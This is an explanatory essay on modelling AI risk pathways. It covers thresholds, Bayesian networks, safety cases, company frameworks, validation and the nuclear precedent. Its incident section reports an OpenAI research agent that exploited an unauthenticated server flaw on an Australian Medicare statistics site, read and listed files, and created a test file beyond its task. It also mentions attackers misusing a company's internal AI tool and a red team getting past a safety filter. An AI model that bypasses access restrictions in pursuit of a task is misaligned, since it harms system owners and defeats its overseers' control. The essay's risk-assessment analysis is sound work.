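Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is 65%. The chance would be the same in a single year if ten developers each took an independent risk of 10%, so a regulator would also have to divide the budget among developers.

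Whoever sets a limit also has to decide how sure the developer must be that the risk is below it. In SaferAI's simulation, the most likely figure for yearly ransomware damage with the AI of October 2025 was $103 million, but there was a 5% chance that expected damage was above $1.7 billion. If the limit were $1 billion, that AI would pass if judged by the most likely figure, but fail if the developer had to be 95% sure that expected damage was below the limit.

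#### A network for tracking the limit

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate how close a system is to a risk threshold. The analyst breaks the threshold into variables, such as the attacker's skill or the quality of the malicious code the AI writes, and updates their probabilities as tests and incident reports come in.

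The proposal includes a way to combine expert opinion with data. The analyst treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of an AI's malicious programs would be good enough to use, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of ten cases. Researchers then test 20 programs and find that eight are good enough:

(2 + 8) / (10 + 20) ≈ 0.33, or 33%

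If an expert's opinion had counted as 100 cases, the result would have moved only to about 23%, so the choice of weight matters a lot when there is little data.

The network avoids one weakness of the thresholds that companies use now. With a cut-off of 60% on a hacking test, a model that scores 59% needs no extra safeguards and one that scores 61% does, even though they are almost equally dangerous. In a network, the two points would change the estimated risk only slightly. Somebody still has to decide at what probability of harm to pause a release, but that probability is closer to what people care about than a test score is.

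Networks and step-by-step scenarios suit different decisions, and in the workshop paper Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need both. A model used to check whether a system has crossed a limit has to be accurate near that limit, while a model used to choose safeguards has to show how each step leads to the next.

### From pathways to a safety case

A developer can use a pathway model as evidence in a safety case, the argument that its system is safe enough. The triage vendor might claim that its next update will keep expected deaths below 0.2 a year. The event tree would support that claim, and the share of planted faults caught in testing would support one of the tree's numbers. A critic who doubts the conclusion can then challenge a particular number.

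A safety case can also supply evidence for a pathway model. If it shows that a system lacks an ability that a route to harm requires, Wisakanto and colleagues would let the assessor give that route a very low probability. They also describe a red team that gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts. An assessor could use that result as partial evidence of how likely a criminal is to get past the filter, after considering how the test differed from real use.

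This exchange can become circular. If the vendor claims in its safety case that nurses catch most errors, and an assessor copies that claim into the pathway model, the resulting low estimate doesn't support the safety case. The assessor has to trace each number back to a measurement or to someone's judgement.

A safety case can't replace the search for pathways. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases aren't meant to cover every scenario or estimate how likely and severe each risk is.

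### What the law requires and what companies publish

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models who sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to modelling systemic risks, under Measure 3.3, and to estimating them. As Jackson and colleagues note, the code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, so a company has considerable freedom to decide which methods qualify.

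California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to define thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against them, and publish the results and their safeguards. The law covers, for example, an event that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Either would be at severity level 2 on CARMA's scale. But the law doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an event, so two companies could comply while accepting very different risks.

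In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks in companies' safety frameworks. The comparison predates any changes that companies made later in the year:

| Company | Threshold | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Capability |
| OpenAI | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
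| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Capability and harm, without a figure |
| Magic | The model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure | Capability, with a figure |
| Meta | The model enables a specified outcome, such as an automated break-in to a fully updated company network | Outcome, scenario and the capabilities needed |

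Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had capability thresholds for cyberattacks but not full pathways. Meta came closest because it linked each outcome to a scenario and to the abilities an AI would need, but it gave no probabilities for the steps. Touzet and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that published risk scenarios usually left out part of the chain between the model and the harm.

Some companies had published even less. xAI relied on having its model refuse harmful requests about cyberattacks and planned to add thresholds later. Nvidia and Cohere acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework.

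Words such as "significantly" make many of these thresholds hard to enforce. OpenAI once proposed a clearer test but later dropped it. The test was whether a model more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out important cyber operations. Many thresholds also don't specify who is using the model, although the same system may help an expert much more than a novice.

Jackson and colleagues also criticise companies for comparing each new model with existing AI instead of with a world without AI. If every release raises the risk by 10% and nobody considers 10% significant, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times what it was at the start. According to Maier, Moonshot used this kind of comparison to justify releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, arguing that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That could be true even though the score on Moonshot's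 own hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81%. A fixed limit, such as 0.2 expected deaths a year for the triage model, doesn't rise when competitors release something more dangerous.

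## Checking a pathway model

The triage model's event tree gives a 1.2% chance each year that a faulty update stays in use for three months. The health ministry can't practically check that figure by waiting to see how often this happens. The chance of ten years without such an event is 89% if the figure is right, 60% if the true yearly chance is 5%, and 99% if it is 0.1%, so ten years without one would not distinguish well between these rates. It would take about 250 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1.2%.

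Analysts can still check the model behind the figure by asking four separate questions:

| Question | Main tests | A bad sign in the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Are the steps causally right? | Expert review, experiments | A nurse explains that the patient's rank sets the time between checks, which the chain leaves out |
| Are important pathways missing? | A second team's list, comparison with incidents | Wrong drug doses harm patients, and no pathway mentions them |
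| Are the numbers calibrated? | Sensitivity analysis, scored forecasts | The vendor's tests catch 50% of faults instead of the expected 70% |
| Would another team reach the same result? | Independent duplicate models | One team rates the model at risk level 4 and another at level 7 |

A pathway model can do well on one check and badly on another. For example, two teams may agree on a wrong number because both copied the same mistake.

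### Testing the causes and finding what is missing

Expert review works best when each reviewer judges the link they know. A nurse can say whether staff recheck waiting patients, and an engineer can say how the vendor chooses its test cases. Reviewers should write down how they think the harm would happen before they read the team's version, because a finished story is easy to accept.

An experiment can test causes that reviewers can only give opinions about. Nurses at randomly chosen departments could rank patients before seeing the model's queue. If these nurses, like the model, put septic patients without a fever near the bottom, then trust in the model isn't the main cause, and teaching nurses to distrust it would save few lives.

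Jackson and colleagues call such checks on single components "partial model validation". They give the example of an uplift study with novice hackers, and suggest comparing its results with the risk model's estimate before adding them to the model. The order matters because data already used to set an estimate can't also be used to test it.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many pathways both have missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team lists 30 pathways for the triage model, the other lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the pathways, the total is:

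24 / 0.6 = 40

Together, the teams listed 36 pathways, so about four are missing by this estimate. The number missing is probably higher, because pathways that are easy for one team to find are usually easy for the other, especially if both used the same workbook.

### Testing the numbers

Sensitivity analysis shows which errors would change a decision. In the earlier comparison, better tests cost about $1 million per death prevented and hourly rechecks about $1.4 million. But if the yearly chance of a faulty update is 5% instead of 10%, better tests cost $2 million per death prevented and rechecks about $1.5 million, because most of the patients that rechecks save have problems unrelated to a faulty update. The ministry's choice depends on whether that chance is above roughly 7%, so this is the number to investigate first.

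Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants also suggested checking whether Shapley values are stable. A Shapley value is one factor's share of a total change, averaged over every order in which the factors could change. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of getting into a network from 60% to 75%, and the chance of then running malicious code from 50% to 70%. The chance of doing both rises by 22.5 percentage points, from 30% to 52.5%.

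| Order of the changes | Due to getting in | Due to running code |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in improves first | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Running code improves first | 10.5 points | 12 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 9 points | 13.5 points |

If a second panel's estimates also make running code the larger factor, the ranking is stable. Both panels could still be wrong, but a ranking that changed with every panel would be a poor guide to where to spend money.

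To test calibration, analysts need forecasts with known outcomes. The early steps of a chain provide these much sooner than the final harm does. The triage team could forecast whether nurses will overrule at least a tenth of low rankings next month, or whether the vendor will catch a particular planted fault. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

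The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives ten events an 80% chance each scores 0.16 if eight of them happen and 0.34 if only five do. Someone who has no idea and answers 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than 0.34.

Good scores on early steps are weak evidence about later ones. A team that understands nurses and software tests may still misjudge how many patients would avoid hospitals after a scandal.

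### Whether another team would agree

To test repeatability, an organiser would give several teams the same system, scope and evidence, and keep the teams apart until they finish. With CARMA's method, the teams should also be the same size, because the method keeps the highest defensible estimate and so gives higher results for larger teams.

The organiser also has to allow for agreement by chance. If two teams each randomly assigned 80% of scenarios to risk level 4 and the rest to level 5, they would agree on 68% of them on average (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement on 70% would therefore be barely better than chance.

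Wisakanto and colleagues report no trial of this kind, so their 2025 paper offers no evidence that the framework gives repeatable results. Experts reviewed the method, and their comments on the consistency of estimates led to revisions, but a favourable review doesn't show that two teams would agree. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the results "may not be perfectly reproducible" and describe the workbook as an alpha version in initial user testing. A trial would be fairly easy to analyse, because assessors already record their assumptions and reasons, and the organiser could see where two teams differed.

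### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers faced the problem of checking such estimates half a century ago. Regulators had assumed that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a melting core could breach the barriers of a large reactor. Regulators then had to show that such a disaster was very unlikely, because they could no longer rule it out.

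In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. His team built event trees and fault trees for two plants and used the results to estimate the risk from 100 reactors. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final Reactor Safety Study in 1975. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the risk of a very deadly nuclear accident with that of a meteorite strike.

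Critics objected to the study's estimates of cancer deaths, its treatment of failures with a common cause and its narrow ranges of uncertainty. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group considered event trees and fault trees a real advance and wanted the NRC to use them more. But it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found the study hard to follow and its summary misleading.

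In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at nuclear power plants. The NRC said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable, but it did not reject the study's method.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps that supplied its cooling system had stopped, and a relief valve had stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

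The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's account of causes. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident also cast doubt on the study's numbers. US power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 years by then, so the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year implied about a 2% chance of a core melt over that period. But one accident isn't enough to establish the true rate, and the Three Mile Island reactor had a different design from the two plants in the study.

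In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident there, the NRC started a programme to calculate how close real equipment failures come to damaging a core. This lets engineers test the early parts of their models without waiting for another meltdown.

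Later studies filled gaps in the first one. In the early 1980s, studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants examined fires and earthquakes in much more depth. From 1988, the NRC asked operators to look for weaknesses in each individual plant. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants used formal panels of experts and reported much wider uncertainty. Outside review of such models later became routine.

The models still left out some risks. Most risk studies had looked at one reactor at a time, but in 2011 a tsunami knocked out the backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three cores melted. By then, the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years, so the 1975 rate implied fewer than one core melt. At least five had occurred, including those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The three at Fukushima had one cause and Chernobyl's design was very different, so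 the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the rate was too low for reactors worldwide.

#### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear plant can run for 40 years with much the same design, so evidence from one decade helps in the next. AI developers, however, may replace a model within months. If the triage vendor updates its model four times a year, analysts get only about three months of evidence on each version.

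Nuclear models also have a common intermediate stage. Almost every severe reactor accident passes through damage to the core, so engineers can compare very different accidents by how close they came to it. AI harms such as misranked patients, stolen passwords and mass unemployment share no such stage, which makes it hard to say what counts as a near miss.

US nuclear operators must report many kinds of equipment failure, whereas analysts of AI often depend on companies to volunteer information. Unlike a stuck valve, a human attacker or an AI agent may look for a way past the next safeguard.

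The precedent of nuclear risk modelling supports building imperfect models and correcting them in public. It is weaker evidence that AI risk models will improve as nuclear ones did, because much of that improvement came from decades of records on similar machines.

### Tracing two incidents of 2026 backward

An incident tests a pathway model only if the analyst wrote the pathway down beforehand, in enough detail for the incident to prove it wrong. An entry consisting only of the word "cyberattack" would match both of the cases below but would not have helped to prevent them.

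#### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and summarises the company's first report. The operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then used a third engineer's computer to drain the funds.

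Tracing back from the loss shows that the hackers needed control of a computer with enough access to move the funds. An overly broad permission to deploy software helped them. They also had to get from the first computers they controlled to others, and on 20 October they exploited an AI tool from inside the company to help them get into the machines of two more engineers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, considers this the only new element. The other steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused passwords, and Segal says "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in how people understand the attack, but his list of conventional steps fits the company's account of it.

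SaferAI's ransomware scenario includes several of these steps, such as getting into a network and moving between machines, but it ends in extortion instead of theft, and its AI belongs to the attacker. The closest published match for the hackers' use of Binance's AI tool is CARMA's poisoned-document pathway, in which an outsider gets an organisation's own AI system to act against it. That pathway ends in leaked data, and it isn't clear from the newspaper's account how the hackers used the tool. An analyst would have needed to combine the two pathways to foresee this theft.

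How much of the loss to attribute to AI depends on what the hackers would have done without the tool:

AI's share = 1 − (chance of success without the tool / chance of success with it)

If the tool raised the hackers' chance of success from 80% to 90%, its share of the damage is 11%, or about $0.7 billion. If it raised their chance from 10% to 90%, its share is 89%, or about $5.6 billion. The lower figure seems more plausible, because the hackers had spent months getting into other computers by conventional means.

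Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, gives AI a larger role in cybercrime. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he told the Oxford Union hacks have become that frequent as AI helps attackers. His claim may be true of the industry, but it isn't evidence about this theft.

The loss was nearly 8,000 times the $0.8 million that a successful attack costs in SaferAI's ransomware scenario. A model that predicts typical attacks well could still badly underestimate total damage if it left out one theft like this.

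#### The Medicare breach

In the second case, on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, though nobody had set out to break in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found that the Medicare site's server would carry out instructions sent through a public page, without a password.

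The agent read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the data it reached included aggregate health statistics.

Tracing backward from the breach, an analyst finds that it required a flaw in the website, an agent able to exploit it, internet access, and the absence of a safeguard to stop the agent from treating bypassing an access restriction as part of its research task. The delay in notifying the Australian agency has separate causes. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing a huge number of past runs, but didn't email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later.

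SaferAI's cyber scenarios all start with a human attacker, so they leave this case out. Mylius analysed a similar setting, an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, but looked for leaks of the company's own code rather than harm to outsiders. CARMA's framework comes closest. Wisakanto and colleagues include "unfettered Internet access" among its examples of starting points and getting past security controls among its examples of hazards, and they tell assessors to look for systems that succeed at something nobody wanted. But they don't join these separate entries into a pathway in which an ordinary research request ends in a break-in.

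The AI caused almost all of this breach, since no person chose the target or the method. But the direct harm was small, and anyone could have found the flaw. OpenAI's report led the agency to start fixing it, which may have prevented a worse attack. An analyst should record that benefit separately, because it doesn't make the agent's behaviour acceptable.

The breach probably doesn't reach even the lowest level on CARMA's severity scale, which starts at one death or $10 million in damage. A database that included only harms above that level would omit it, even though analysts may learn more about AI agents from it than from the Binance theft. Like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the breach is useful as evidence of how a more serious failure could happen.

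According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the breach but not the findings behind them, so outsiders can't yet make full use of the review to check a pathway model. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". Penalties could make companies more careful, but also less willing to report what they find unless the law protects those who come forward.

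### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Analysts can fit almost any pathway model to an incident after it happens. They can prevent this by stating in advance what they expect. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, October 2026) does this for terrorism. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

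Predictions about who would be involved in an attack, or which safeguard would be missing, test a model's account of causes because they can turn out to be clearly wrong. A forecast that an attack has a 5% chance of happening in a given year is hard to fault whether or not one happens.

One limit of this test is that the nine predictions can't be scored until the first attack happens, and that single attack would decide all of them. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is about six out of nine, but one surprising feature of the attack could make most of them wrong together. In that case, even nine misses would be little stronger evidence against the model than one. Judges would also need to agree beforehand on what makes an attack "major" or "AI-enabled", which the Binance case suggests would be difficult. A correct prediction is also weak evidence for the model if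 any newspaper reader would have made it.

The triage team could get results sooner by making predictions before the next few updates. It might predict that the first serious fault will affect fewer than 1% of patients, that a nurse will report it before the weekly audit finds it, and that the vendor's test set will contain no patients of the kind affected. If the audit instead finds a fault that affects a fifth of all patients, the team has misunderstood both the faults and the safeguards.

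### The 2026 workshop

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues compares SaferAI's scenarios with the Bayesian network for tracking risk thresholds:

| | Step-by-step scenarios | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A particular attacker, target and method | A limit that the risk should not cross |
| Main result | A range for expected yearly damage | The probability that the risk has crossed the limit |
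| Defences | Fixed | Variables that can change |
| Main weakness | A few scenarios have to stand for many | The number of probabilities grows quickly |

This comparison covers only the methods' designs, because nobody has run both methods on the same system to see which predicts better. Developers of both methods helped write the paper, as did Wisakanto from CARMA. They know the methods well but are not neutral judges.

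The 22 experts considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and people build the models partly to prevent them. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, estimates of the damage differ between sources, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI for everyday work, there will also be fewer attacks without AI to use as a baseline.

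Using language models as simulated experts is circular, because analysts would be relying on AI to estimate the dangers of AI. A more capable model might give biased answers about risks from systems like itself, and analysts have few real outcomes to check those answers against.

Participants expected the field to need several models of each risk. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no track record yet, so analysts must choose the weights by judgement. They can still compare models that disagree to learn which assumptions matter most.

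A more practical proposal is to keep a register of every assumption, the evidence for it and the analyst's confidence in it. The analyst would update the model when an assumption fails or a much stronger AI system comes out, instead of waiting for an annual review. Staff cuts should trigger an update to the triage model, because many of its estimates assume that somebody is watching the waiting room.

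The paper's research priorities include:

- common standards for reporting test results
- tests designed for specific risk scenarios
- ways to judge whether an estimate is a lower bound, a middle figure or an upper bound
- experiments that check single parts of a model

It also recommends independent evaluators, shared incident records and legal protection for people who report risks in good faith. One example is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports that airlines hesitated to give directly to regulators. Jackson and colleagues consider such arrangements more urgent than settling every technical question. The breach in Australia supports their view, since better mathematics would not have made the findings public.

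### Objections to the method

Critics often complain that risk models give a false sense of precision. A figure such as 0.33 deaths a year looks like a measurement but is the product of several guesses. To address this, CARMA uses broad bands and SaferAI publishes ranges. Both help, but the Reactor Safety Study also published ranges, and they were far too narrow. Adding detail can make the problem worse, and workshop participants doubted that the available data could support very detailed models. A better safeguard is to show how wrong a number would have to be to change the decision, as with the 7% chance of a faulty update.

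No list of pathways is complete. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their method can't fully deal with risks nobody has imagined, and they recommend leaving an ample margin for them. Analysts can use past incidents to estimate how large that margin should be. If earlier models had included only 14 of 20 later triage incidents, an analyst might multiply the estimated number of incidents by 20/14, or about 1.4. This works for common faults but not for a rare disaster missing from the records. It also makes sense to favour safeguards that don't depend on knowing the cause, such as hourly rechecks.

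The people who know a system best often have an interest in the result. A vendor's assessors could choose a narrow scope or favourable estimates without writing anything false. Supporters reply that a pathway model exposes its assumptions to criticism, but this works only if outsiders can see the model and have enough access to the system to test it. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic models and outside evaluators to challenge them. They agreed that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit its models. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one.

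An independent body can still face pressure. Participants liked the idea of one like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many research groups. But they noted that governments have pushed that panel towards cautious conclusions, and AI companies and their governments could do the same to a similar body for AI.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can test the most important numbers. Jackson and colleagues reply that a risk model only has to help people make reasonable decisions, not predict the future perfectly. Without a model, officials would still have to guess, and others would find it harder to examine their reasons. This is a good defence of using pathway models to find weak safeguards or compare remedies, where analysts can test many of the steps, but a much weaker defence of using an untested total to declare a system safe. The NRC made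 a similar distinction in 1979, when it kept the trees but stopped relying on the overall risk figure.
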